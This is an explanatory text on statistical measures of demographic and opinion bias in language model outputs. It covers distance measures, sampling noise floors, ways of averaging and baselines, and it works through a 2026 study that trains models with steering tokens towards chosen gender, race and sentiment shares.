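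Averaged over the four models, 96% of the faces for nurses were women and 85% were adults aged 20 to 49. The JS divergences are nearly equal, at 0.150 for gender and 0.146 for age, but they are 70% and 46% of their respective maximums. After this scaling, age might still be the most uneven attribute for most of the other jobs, since many were closer to gender balance. But the youngest band covers ages 0 to 19, so a target of equal shares would require a third of surgeons to be under 20. Much of the measured age bias comes from that target, and no distance measure can correct it.

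### Ordered categories

TV, KL, JS and Hellinger all treat categories as unordered, so rearranging the categories doesn't change the scores. This is appropriate for race or religion but loses information about ordered attributes such as age, income or agreement with a statement.

Suppose the target for a set of characters is 40% in their twenties, 30% in their thirties, 20% in their forties and 10% in their fifties. Models A and B both produce too few characters in their twenties. Model A's share of characters in their thirties is 20 percentage points too high, while model B's share in their fifties is 20 points too high.

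| | Twenties | Thirties | Forties | Fifties | TV | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Models A and B both have a TV distance of 0.20 from the target, because each puts a fifth of its characters in the wrong age band. Their Wasserstein distances differ. The target's cumulative shares are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Model A's are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90, which differ from the target's only at the first step, by 0.20, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.20. Model B's are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70, which differ by 0.20 at all three steps, so its distance is the sum, 0.60. Each step is a decade, so model A's characters are about two years too old on average and model B's about six.

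The use of the Wasserstein distance for language models comes largely from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys, and compared the answers of nine models with those of the public. They argue that TV and KL are misleading for questions with ordered options. If everyone in a survey answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "Not at all", but TV is 1 for both models. Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the options, calculate the Wasserstein distance and divide it by N − 1, where N is the number of options. They subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

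Numbering the options assumes that the step from "A great deal" to "A fair amount" is equal to every other step, which the wording doesn't guarantee. Some options also don't fit on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and compare them separately, and they place options such as "Neither good nor bad" at the average of the others. If the options are "Very good", "Very bad" and "Neither good nor bad", their positions are 1, 2 and 1.5. The largest possible distance is then 1, so dividing by the number of options minus one, as for an ordinary question, would halve every score.

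In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) apply the same measure to a survey question about how important God is in people's lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked models to answer as particular kinds of people and divided the Wasserstein distance by 9, the largest possible distance on that scale. When the Polish model Bielik answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it gave 5 about 90% of the time. Among real respondents of that description, 37% chose 10. The score was 0.365, so the model's answers would have to move by an average of 3.3 points to match the real distribution.

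The Wasserstein distance can be low for a model that always chooses a middle option, since no answer is very far from the middle. In the age example, a model that made every character thirty-something would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.80, or 0.27 after dividing by 3. Its TV would be 0.70, close to the maximum of 0.90 for that target. Reports on an ordered attribute should therefore include both, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far the answers are from the target and TV measures how many are in the wrong category.

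If a researcher numbers unordered categories and calculates a Wasserstein distance from those numbers, the result depends on an arbitrary numbering. If the researcher instead sets the distance between any two categories to 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation (TV) distance.

### What recent studies use

The table lists the target and measure in several studies. Some of them compare the target with the distribution in a dataset or a set of retrieved images instead of generated text.

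| Study | What it compares | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* | Words for gender and racial groups | Equal shares | TV |
| Hirota and colleagues | Characters' traits, by the user's gender or race | Equal shares across users | TV divided by its maximum |
| Jiang and colleagues | Attributes of generated text | Chosen shares | MAE |
| Shrestha and Srinivasan | Gender by profession | Labour statistics, as one of two targets | Half of KL(target ‖ model) |
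| *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* | Groups in test datasets | Population shares, or equal shares where no statistics exist | KL(dataset ‖ target) |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Gender, age and race of retrieved faces | Equal shares | JS divergence, natural log |
| Zheng and colleagues | Characters' demographics | Population shares | JS divergence, from 0 to 1 |
| Elle | Preferences of reward models | Answers from surveys and users | JS distance if unordered, Wasserstein if ordered, each divided by its maximum |
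| Santurkar and colleagues | Survey answers | Answers from the American public | 1 minus Wasserstein divided by N − 1 |
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Answers on a ten-point scale | World Values Survey answers | Wasserstein divided by 9 |

The reward models in Elle's study score answers during the training of other models. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) applies HELM's formula to dataset text and does not adjust for the length of the word lists.

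Measures with the same name can differ by a constant factor. For an even gender split in a profession with 10% women, Shrestha and Srinivasan's formula gives a score of 0.18, while the standard formula for KL(target ‖ model) gives 0.37. Gibbs and Su point out that some authors leave the factor of one half out of TV, which doubles every score.

Some studies don't measure a distance. Gadhia and colleagues instead report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a female character at different stages of training. After the final stage, the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model wrote about women half of the time, their share would rise to 76%. An odds ratio shows the direction and size of a change, but not whether it brought the model closer to a given target.

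Using several measures can help if they are compatible. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compares models with public opinion in Asian countries using JS, Hellinger and Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score. For Llama 3.2 1B in Taiwan, it lists an alignment score of 0.95 and a Hellinger distance of 0.86. By the inequalities above, that Hellinger distance implies a TV of at least 0.74, and so a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.74 steps. An alignment score of 0.95 would allow this only if the questions had about 16 ordered options. The two figures probably describe different questions, since the paper associates the high alignment scores with questions that are not about religion.

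Shankar and colleagues also found that asking Gemma 3 about Sri Lanka in Sinhala instead of English cut JS from 0.47 to 0.32 but Hellinger only from 0.49 to 0.47. They suggest that the local language improves the overlap between the distributions while more fundamental shifts in probability remain. The mathematics doesn't support this distinction, because for any one question the JS divergence in natural logarithms is always between 0.69 and 1 times the squared Hellinger distance, so the two measures respond to nearly the same errors. The contrast more likely comes from averaging over questions, or from the version of JS they calculated, since they call it both a divergence and a distance.

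### Training losses and reported scores

KL is common as a *training loss*, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, while TV and MAE are easier to interpret in reports. Jiang and colleagues use KL for fine-tuning and MAE to report their results.

One reason to train with KL is that language models are already trained with it. Ordinary training on text minimises the cross-entropy, which equals KL(data ‖ model) plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. Unlike TV, KL is also a sum of one term per token, so a training program can process a text one token at a time.

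KL(target ‖ model) also gives a stronger training signal when a group is missing. A model calculates a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the scores according to the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as a score changes. Suppose the model chooses between a word for a woman, with probability p, and a word for a man, and the target share of women is q. With respect to the score of the word for a woman, the slope of KL(target ‖ model) is p − q, and the slope of TV is p(1 − p) in size, whatever the target. As p approaches 0, the TV slope also approaches 0, while the KL slope approaches −q.

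If the target is 4% women and the model's probability is 0.01%, the slope of KL is about 0.04 and the slope of TV is about 0.0001. Training with TV would barely change the model, even though women are almost entirely absent from its outputs. As the model approaches the target, the slope of KL shrinks to zero, so the adjustments become smaller. The slope of TV does not, and it changes sign abruptly at the target, so training can overshoot.

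These advantages matter less in a report, where readers can understand TV and MAE as percentages. A KL divergence of 0.18 has no everyday meaning, and estimates of KL from small samples tend to be too high.

Researchers should give the formula for whichever measure they choose, including the order of the arguments for KL, the base of the logarithm, and any smoothing or normalisation. They should also report each group's share of the outputs, so that readers can see that model X never wrote about a woman, and can calculate a different measure if they prefer one.

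## Sampling error, averaging and baselines

A distance calculated from 100 stories may differ from the distance for the model's underlying probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to make the nurse in each story a woman or a man. Exactly 50 of the 100 nurses will be women only about 8% of the time. In every other sample, the total variation distance (TV) from equal shares is above zero, and in about 6% of all samples it is 0.10 or more.

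### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is the average score that a model matching its target exactly would get over many samples of a given size. For TV, it follows from the binomial distribution. If a category has a target share p and the model writes N stories in separate calls, the number of stories in that category has a variance of Np(1 − p). The observed share therefore has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). With enough stories the share is roughly normally distributed, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. TV is half the sum of these gaps over all categories:

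noise floor ≈ ½ Σ √(2p(1 − p)/(πN)) = Σ √(p(1 − p)/(2πN))

*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) takes the formula for the full sum from *On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015) and notes that the error is largest when the shares are equal. In that case, the floor for k categories is √((k − 1)/(2πN)).

| Labelled stories | 2 categories | 5 categories | 7 categories |
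|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many stories. For a target of 87% women, the floor with 100 stories is 0.027. The invented nurse stories, with 90 women and 10 men, scored 0.03 against that target, which is about what a model that matched the target exactly would score on average with 100 stories.

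N counts only the stories with a label. If a model's mapped-output rate is 0.20, then 100 requests give 20 usable stories and a two-category floor of 0.09. The formula also assumes that each story comes from a separate call. A model that writes all its nurse stories in one list can balance later answers against earlier ones and score below the floor. A larger sample lowers the floor but does not correct labelling errors.

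Sampling error also keeps the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence above zero on average, even when the model's true distribution matches the target. For small gaps, KL(sample ‖ target) is roughly half the sum of (observed share − p)²/p, where p is each category's target share. The average squared gap is the variance p(1 − p)/N, so each category adds (1 − p)/(2N) on average. The target shares add up to one, so the total for k categories is about (k − 1)/(2N) in natural-log units. With 100 stories, that is 0.005 for two categories and 0.02 for five.

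KL(target ‖ sample) is infinite whenever the sample misses a category that the target includes. Because this can happen by chance, the expected value is infinite even for a perfectly matched model. For example, if women make up 4% of the target, 29% of 30-story samples from such a model will include no women. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finite samples cannot in general estimate KL to a chosen precision, and uses total variation (TV) distance instead.

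For the Wasserstein-1 distance, each cumulative share F is also a binomial share, so the floor is the sum of √(2F(1 − F)/(πN)) over the first k − 1 categories. With five equal age bands and 100 stories, the floor is 0.14 steps.

### Why averaging does not remove the floor

Suppose a model is perfectly balanced for each of 40 occupations, and a researcher scores it using 100 stories per occupation. The average TV will be about 0.040, with a standard error of about 0.005. Because this average is eight standard errors from zero, it looks like a small but precisely measured bias, even though the model has none.

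TV ignores the direction of errors, so chance errors don't cancel across occupations. Adding more occupations shrinks the standard error without reducing the 0.040, which makes the false result look more certain. Sampling more stories per occupation would reduce the 0.040.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved a similar result for gaps in a classifier's performance between groups of people. Sample estimates of both the average gap and the largest gap are too high on average. When they simulated dividing 5,000 people evenly into more and more groups, the overestimate grew for all six measures they tested. An attribute with many categories, such as nationality, can therefore look more biased than gender only because each category has fewer stories.

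The same problem affects comparisons between models. If two models are both perfectly balanced, but one has 400 labelled stories per occupation and the other has 30, their average scores will be about 0.02 and 0.07.

### Allowing for the floor

The most general solution is to simulate the matched model. A program draws N labels from the target distribution, calculates the score exactly as for the real model, and repeats this several thousand times. The average of the simulated scores is the noise floor, and their range shows how high a matched model can score by chance. This works for any distance measure, any way of averaging and any mix of sample sizes.

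For one occupation, an exact binomial test serves the same purpose when there are two categories, and an exact multinomial test does when there are more. If the target is equal shares, 60 women in 100 stories gives a p-value of 0.057 and 61 gives 0.035, so only the second result counts as evidence of a gap at the usual 5% threshold. The p-value does not measure the size of the gap. It is below 0.05 for 5,100 women in 10,000 stories, where TV is only 0.01, but it is 0.12 for 14 women in 20 stories, where TV is 0.20.

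To estimate the size of a difference, a researcher can subtract the floor expected from sampling error from the score. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DefaultShift*, which compared image generators with faster versions of them. They asked each model for pictures of 48 objects, such as a car, without naming a colour, and measured how the distribution over 11 colours changed. Their reference was also a sample, which raises the floor by a factor of √2 if both samples are the same size.

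With 64 images per prompt from each model, the smallest change had a raw TV of 0.204, of which about 0.150 was noise. The largest had a raw TV of 0.454, or 0.303 after subtracting the noise. The subtraction raised the ratio of the largest change to the smallest from about two to nearly six.

They left negative corrected scores as they were instead of rounding them up to zero. Rounding would discard the negative errors and keep the positive ones, which would bring back into an average some of the upward bias that the correction had removed.

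Subtraction overcorrects when the model really is skewed. With 90 women in 100 stories, chance hardly ever moves the share below 50%, so the raw score of 0.40 has almost no upward bias, and subtracting 0.04 makes it too low. In simulations by Yin and colleagues where the two distributions differed, raw TV was on average 0.071 too high and the corrected score was 0.034 too low.

They also simulated pairs of identical distributions to see how often each method reported a difference that wasn't there. The intended rate was 5%.

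| Method | Average error when there is no difference | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Raw TV | 0.197 | 98% |
| TV minus the floor | 0.008 | 56% |
| Cross-fitting | 0.001 | 5.2% |
| Permutation test | – | 4.9% |

Subtraction removes most of the bias, but the usual intervals around the corrected score still miss the true value far more often than they should. Cross-fitting splits the sample in two. The researcher uses one half to find which categories are above the reference and which are below, then measures the gaps in the other half, counting a gap as negative if its direction has reversed. After swapping the halves and repeating this, the researcher averages the two results. If there is no real difference, the chance gaps in the two halves are unrelated and cancel on average. But each half is small, so the method can miss real differences. For a true TV of 0.15, it detected the difference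 in 75% of simulations with 32 samples per model and in 92% with 64.

### Ways of averaging

If stories about nurses skew female and stories about carpenters skew male, pooling the stories lets the two skews cancel, while the mean of the distances for each occupation counts both. A publisher who wants women to make up half of all the characters in a textbook needs the pooled figure, but checking whether the textbook repeats occupational stereotypes requires the distance for each occupation.

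The table compares three hypothetical models on ten occupations, with equal shares of women and men as the target. Model D's share of women is 0.3 above the target in five occupations and 0.3 below it in the other five. Model E's share is 0.15 above the target in all ten. Model F matches the target in nine occupations but writes only women in the tenth.

| Model | Mean signed error | Mean TV | Worst occupation |
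|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Each column has a different winner, so a paper that reports only one of them has in effect chosen the ranking.

Signed errors have the statistical advantage of averaging out to zero for a matched model as the number of occupations grows. With more than two categories, a researcher needs one signed error per category. Yin and colleagues found that two of the faster image generators produced fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a third, with a similar total variation distance, did the opposite.

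The average also depends on how much weight each occupation gets. Suppose 90% of users' requests are for stories about engineers, where TV is 0.05, and 10% are for stories about midwives, where it is 0.45. The average is 0.25 if the two occupations count equally and 0.09 if they are weighted by use. Weighting by use describes a typical request, but it requires usage data that outside researchers rarely have, and it can hide a severe skew in an occupation that few people ask about. With equal weights, the average depends on which occupations the researcher listed. For example, a list with ten kinds of engineer and one kind of nurse gives engineering ten times the weight of nursing.

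Anyone combining several datasets into one benchmark must also decide how much each dataset counts. *SimBench* includes at most 500 questions from each dataset to stop the largest from dominating the score, but datasets with fewer than that still count for less.

Reporting the worst occupation's score next to the average would reveal model F's problem. But the maximum has a higher noise floor than the average, because it selects the sample with the largest chance deviation. Among 40 perfectly balanced occupations with 100 stories each, the worst will typically score about 0.12, so the simulation of the matched model should record the maximum too.

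It also matters which groups score worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik on survey answers from the five demographic groups it had represented worst. All five improved, and measured bias fell by 16.8%. The five worst groups had all been American, but after training they were all groups of elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. The change in the worst five doesn't establish this on its own, because once the original groups improve enough, others take their place even if their own scores stay the same. A reader needs every group's score before and after training to tell whether the bias was redistributed.

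### Intervals when prompts are related

A researcher who wants more data on nurses might write ten versions of the request and collect 100 stories from each. The 1,000 stories come from only ten prompts, and a quirk in one prompt's wording affects all 100 of its stories.

Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 stories from ten prompts, and the share of women averages 50% but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Treating the stories as independent draws gives a 95% interval of about 3 points either side of the estimate. Allowing for the differences between wordings widens it to about 7 points. Generating ten times as many stories from the same prompts would narrow it only to about 6 points, while spreading the original 1,000 stories evenly over 20 prompts would narrow it to about 5.

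*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on ordinary capability tests. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for related questions. The test was therefore as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. For MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

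Whether prompts count as a sample depends on the claim. If a product always sends the same prompt, repeated answers to it are independent draws from the distribution that matters, and the simple interval is correct. If the claim is about requests for nurse stories in general, the interval must also account for variation between wordings. If the claim is about occupations in general, the interval must account for variation between occupations as well.

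The bootstrap can provide such intervals. For a signed error, a program draws occupations at random with replacement, then draws wordings within each occupation, keeping all the stories from one wording together. It recalculates the average for each resample, and the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Yin and colleagues resampled whole objects. In their data, differences between objects accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores and differences in prompt wording for only 3%, so adding objects would have improved precision more than adding wordings.

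Bootstrapping unsigned distances adds the sampling bias a second time, because each resample has its own chance errors on top of those in the original sample. For the 40 balanced occupations, resampling the stories would raise the average score from 0.040 to about 0.056, when the true value is zero. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and estimated the variation between them. When they corrected the estimate for sampling error only once, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value. After a second correction, for the noise that the bootstrap adds, at least 93% of the intervals contained it in every scenario they tried.

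A simpler option is to calculate one cross-fitted score per occupation and resample those scores, not the stories. The two halves should then contain different wordings, because a quirk of a wording used in both would look like a real gap.

Miller recommends comparing two models by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If the two models' scores vary equally across occupations and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller also suggests using token probabilities where they are available, since they involve no sampling and so have no noise floor. They still vary between prompts, and they are not the right elicitation method for every use.

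### Baselines

Even a precise score is hard to judge without a baseline. The simplest baselines are a uniform guess and total collapse, where every answer falls in one category. If the target for nurses is 87% women, a uniform guess has a TV of 0.37, a model that makes every nurse a woman scores 0.13, and one that makes every nurse a man scores 0.87. A model with a TV of 0.20 would be closer to the target than the uniform guess but further from it than the model that makes every nurse a woman. When the target is equal shares, the uniform guess matches it exactly, so only collapse gives a useful comparison.

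*SimBench* scores a model by how much closer it comes to human survey answers than a uniform guess does. The score divides by the guess's average distance from those answers over the whole dataset, because dividing question by question would mean dividing by zero wherever people's answers were evenly spread.

Human answers can provide a more demanding baseline. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to label the kind of solidarity or anti-solidarity towards migrants that each passage expressed. For each passage, they compared the distribution of human labels with the distribution of votes from three models. They also compared two randomly assigned groups of the human annotators with each other.

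| Comparison with human labels | TV |
|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.45 |
| Three models together | 0.49 |
| Single models | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Model labels shuffled between passages | 0.75 |

On its own, 0.49 looks like a poor match. But it covers 87% of the distance from the shuffled labels to the human baseline.

Part of the human figure is sampling noise. No passage had more than five annotators, so splitting them evenly left at most two or three in each group. If annotators were equally likely to choose either of two labels, two groups of two people would have an average TV of 0.375 by chance alone. The single models were also at a disadvantage, because one label can never match a divided set of human labels, while three models can give different labels. The lower score for the three models together is therefore weak evidence that they reproduce human disagreement.

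With more people, a random split gives a much lower baseline. In a survey of 1,000 people with five equally popular answers, two halves of 500 would differ by a TV of about 0.05. A paper that uses a human baseline should therefore report how many people were in each half and compare the model with a group of the same size.

Studies of occupations could also use shuffled labels as a check. Shuffling a model's stories between occupations preserves the overall share of women but removes any link between gender and job. If the shuffled stories match the workforce shares as closely as the original ones do, then how the model assigns gender to jobs has not brought its stories any closer to those shares.

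## A published study worked through

In a paper presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues tried to train language models to produce a chosen output distribution. Their tables are detailed enough for a reader to rescale the scores, compare them with chance and check one elicitation method against another.

### Design

The study covers 39 occupations, 25 in the UK and 14 in the US, and three attributes: gender with two categories, race with five and sentiment with three. Gender has two targets, workforce shares and equal shares. Jiang and colleagues had no real-world statistics for race or sentiment, although the US labour statistics that Shrestha and Srinivasan used do cover race. They therefore used only equal shares and only the US occupations for these two attributes, which makes six tasks in total. The four models are small post-trained ones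 from 2024: Qwen2.5 at 7B and 1.5B parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The main test asks direct questions, such as "What is the gender of the nurse?", instead of using stories. GPT-5.1 wrote 100 rewordings of the question for each occupation, and the tested model answered each one at temperature 1 without truncation. Each answer comes from a different wording, so a quirk in one prompt can affect only one answer in 100. Jiang and colleagues then calculated the mean absolute error (MAE) for each occupation and averaged it over occupations.

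The training method adds a *steering token* for each category, which the model generates before its answer. One part of the training uses KL(target ‖ model) to move the steering tokens' probabilities towards the target shares. The other part is a preference loss, which raises the probability of desirable texts and lowers that of undesirable ones. This loss teaches the model to follow the token for "woman" with an answer about a woman. The trained model in effect picks a category at random, weighted by the learned probabilities, and then writes a text to match.

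The KL loss and the preference loss both matter. For Qwen2.5 7B on UK gender with equal shares, removing the KL loss raised the MAE from 0.05 to 0.50, while removing the preference loss left it about the same (0.04). On American gender with workforce shares, however, removing the preference loss raised the MAE from 0.09 to 0.28.

A developer could also pick a gender with a random number generator and name it in the prompt. This needs no training and works on closed models, whereas steering tokens require access to the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues did not include this approach as a baseline. They compared their method with the untrained model, a prompt that states the target, ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

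### The results rescaled

The table gives the MAE for Qwen2.5 7B. For equal targets, the percentage in brackets is the MAE as a share of its maximum possible value, which is 0.50 for gender, 0.44 for sentiment and 0.32 for race. The workforce columns have no common maximum because the maximum depends on each occupation's shares.

| Method | UK gender, workforce | UK gender, equal | US gender, workforce | US gender, equal | Race, equal | Sentiment, equal |
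|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.132 | 0.308 (62%) | 0.130 | 0.306 (61%) | 0.319 (100%) | 0.405 (91%) |
| Target stated in prompt | 0.209 | 0.331 (66%) | 0.231 | 0.409 (82%) | 0.240 (75%) | 0.444 (100%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.080 (16%) | 0.247 | 0.051 (10%) | 0.123 (38%) | 0.162 (36%) |
| DPO | 0.193 | 0.500 (100%) | 0.177 | 0.500 (100%) | 0.264 (83%) | 0.364 (82%) |
| Steering tokens | 0.093 | 0.046 (9%) | 0.086 | 0.061 (12%) | 0.111 (35%) | 0.114 (26%) |

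Without training, the model scores 0.319 for race and 0.306 for American gender, but the two scores have different maximums. The race score is almost at its maximum, so nearly every answer for a given occupation named the same race. The gender score is 61% of its maximum, which corresponds to an average split of about 81 to 19.

Jiang and colleagues summarise each method by the plain average of its six scores, which is 0.267 for the untrained model. Total collapse in one of the equal-target gender columns adds 0.083 to this average, but total collapse in the race column adds only 0.053. Gender also fills four of the six columns. A method that corrected gender bias but not race bias would therefore get a much better average than one that did the opposite.

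Rescaling the four equal-target columns changes how much bias seems to remain for this model, but not how the five methods rank. After training with steering tokens, the raw scores for race and sentiment are nearly the same, but race is still at 35% of its maximum and sentiment at 26%, compared with 9% and 12% for gender.

The average also doesn't show where the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from. Steering tokens lower the average from 0.135 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.085, a 37% reduction. More than half of that difference comes from American gender with workforce shares as the target, where ordinary fine-tuning left the model further from the target than it was without fine-tuning.

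Stating the target in the prompt mostly failed. When Jiang and colleagues asked for equal shares of positive, negative and neutral moods, Qwen2.5 7B gave a single mood for each occupation. Its MAE for race improved to 0.240 for every occupation. With a target of 20% for each of five races, the MAE is exactly 0.24 whenever only two races appear and each has at least 20% of the answers. The prompt therefore probably raised the number of races from one to two, but the MAE would be the same whether they split 50 to 50 or 80 to 20.

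### Collapse and chance

After DPO, all four models scored exactly 0.500 on gender when measured against equal shares, in both countries and for every occupation. This is the maximum score, so all 100 answers for an occupation must have given the same gender, though that gender may have differed between occupations.

When outputs are compared with workforce shares, even a severe skew can produce a moderate score like DPO's 0.193 and 0.177. In one of the paper's examples, the model never named a woman as a software developer after DPO, but its MAE was only 0.21 because women are 21% of American software developers. The untrained model named women 8% of the time, for an MAE of 0.13.

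Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to DPO's tendency to settle on a single best answer, but the cause is not clear. Their explanation fits the workforce targets, where the preferred answer in most training pairs for software developers is a man. It is weaker for equal targets, where the preferred answer is a man in half of the pairs and a woman in the other half, so the preferences should roughly cancel.

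At the other extreme, the best gender scores are close to the noise floor, which is about 0.04 for two equal categories and 100 answers. With steering tokens, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.046 on UK gender with equal shares. The reported standard deviation across occupations is 0.030, about what chance would produce if the model were perfectly balanced. The average over 25 occupations therefore has a standard error of 0.006, which puts the score about one standard error above the floor. The model may be perfectly balanced on these questions, and no other method could have scored much lower.

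The American score of 0.061 is about 2.6 standard errors above the floor, so a small imbalance probably remains. The floors for race and sentiment are about 0.03 and 0.04, far below the trained model's scores of 0.111 and 0.114.

Jiang and colleagues also resampled the answers to compute 95% intervals. The interval for the score of 0.046 runs from 0.04 to 0.08. Its midpoint, 0.06, is above the score, as expected when resampling adds sampling noise a second time. The intervals do not include variation between occupations.

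### Token probabilities and sampled answers

Jiang and colleagues sample answers and also read the probabilities of the words for "male" and "female" at the first step of the answer. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions for the untrained Qwen2.5 7B on UK occupations. The sampled answers have an MAE of 0.132 from workforce shares and 0.308 from equal shares, so the model seems to follow the labour market. The token probabilities are closer to equal shares (MAE 0.11) than to workforce shares (0.25), so the model seems fairly balanced.

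The order also reverses for the American occupations, though not for the other three models. Jiang and colleagues describe the token probabilities as consistent with the sampled answers. That is true of the averages over the four gender tasks, which for the untrained model are 0.22 from samples and 0.23 from token probabilities, but not when each target is considered separately.

The gap probably arises because the model usually starts its answer with something else, such as "The gender of". The probabilities of "male" and "female" as opening words then describe answers that the model rarely gives. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* presents the ability of token probabilities to show a trend even when the model generates some other word as an advantage, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what users receive.

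### Llama 3.1 8B in two studies

For Llama 3.1 8B, Jiang and colleagues measured an MAE of 0.342 for UK occupations and 0.356 for American ones, which means splits of about 85 to 15. These results conflict with the score of 0.0008 that Shrestha and Srinivasan reported when they compared the same model's outputs with equal shares. Under Shrestha and Srinivasan's formula, a gap of 0.356 in every occupation would score 0.18, more than 200 times what they reported.

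Part of the explanation may be how Shrestha and Srinivasan turned sentence losses into shares. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, and a sentence's loss can be either the sum or the mean of its tokens' losses. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that the sum gives the true log-probability of the sequence, while the mean adjusts for its length. Shrestha and Srinivasan do not specify which they used, but they describe the loss as reflecting the model's perplexity, a standard measure based on the mean.

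Using the mean loss has the same effect as raising each sentence's probability to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. This flattens the shares, as a temperature of n would. Suppose an eight-token sentence is nine times as probable with "man" as with "woman". Its true shares are 90% and 10%, but the mean loss gives 57% and 43%.

If they did use the mean, flattening could explain much of the conflict, but probably not all of it. A score of 0.0008 corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47. Reversing the flattening for an eight-token sentence gives about 71 to 29, which is clearly skewed but less so than Jiang and colleagues' results. The remaining difference could come from the occupations or the task. Comparing two ready-made sentences depends partly on how common words such as "man" and "woman" are, while a direct question makes the model name a gender.

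Shrestha and Srinivasan took sentence loss from *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), which used it for a different purpose. *MISGENDERED* filled a gap in a sentence with each of 11 pronouns and recorded which version had the lowest loss. The sum and the mean give the same version the lowest loss as long as all versions have the same number of tokens, so the choice between them matters little for that task, but it matters a great deal for estimating shares.

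Jiang and colleagues' token probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B were also far from equal shares, with an MAE of 0.30 in the UK and 0.26 in the US, so reading probabilities instead of sampling doesn't by itself remove the skew. Someone could test the explanation by recalculating Shrestha and Srinivasan's scores with summed losses. Until then, their near-zero scores are weak evidence that these models treat the genders equally.

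### Stories

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models for a short story about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, and used another model, Qwen3-30B, to label the stories. They left out race because they considered it inappropriate to build into stories. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) from equal shares for Qwen2.5 7B on UK gender.

| Measured from | Before training | With steering tokens |
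|---|---|---|
| Sampled short answers | 0.308 | 0.046 |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Sampled stories | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Training almost eliminated the gap in short answers but had no effect on the stories. The token probabilities moved slightly away from the target, but they may mean little after training because the model now starts its answer with a steering token.

The other models show the same pattern. Across four models and four gender tasks, the story score improved in five cases, got worse in six and stayed the same in five. No improvement was larger than 0.03. Sentiment scores were more encouraging, falling for all four models. The largest drop was from 0.30 to 0.13, for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

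Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. If so, the steering tokens may appear in the right proportions without determining the characters' gender. For short answers, they show that the probability of the "male" token closely matches the share of male answers, but they give no such comparison for stories. They also describe the story test both as a check on whether the trained distribution carries over to stories and as a setting with its own training data. The failure on stories could therefore mean that the effect did not transfer from short answers or, if the models were also trained on stories, that the method failed on a task it was trained for.

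The labelling could also be the cause, because a judge that assigns unstated genders based on occupation would give those stories the same labels before and after training. The paper has no accuracy figures for the judge.

Other evidence suggests that short tests poorly predict bias in longer texts. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks, including bedtime stories, for seven models. The model that looked least biased on the short tests also looked least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict.

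A training method that scores complete texts might do better. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) describe one in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. They repeatedly sample outputs from the model during training and penalise the squared gap between the observed and target shares, along with any drift from the original model. Their formula subtracts the part of the squared gap that comes from sampling error, so on average chance differences do not count as bias. Any function that returns a label can assign outputs to categories, including a judge that reads whole stories.

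### What the study supports

The results support the narrow conclusion that training with steering tokens can bring these four models' answers close to a chosen distribution when someone asks them directly for a person's gender. When the target is equal shares, the answers are sometimes so close that a sample of 100 can't distinguish them from the target. DPO is unsuitable for this purpose. The results do not support using the trained models to write gender-balanced stories.

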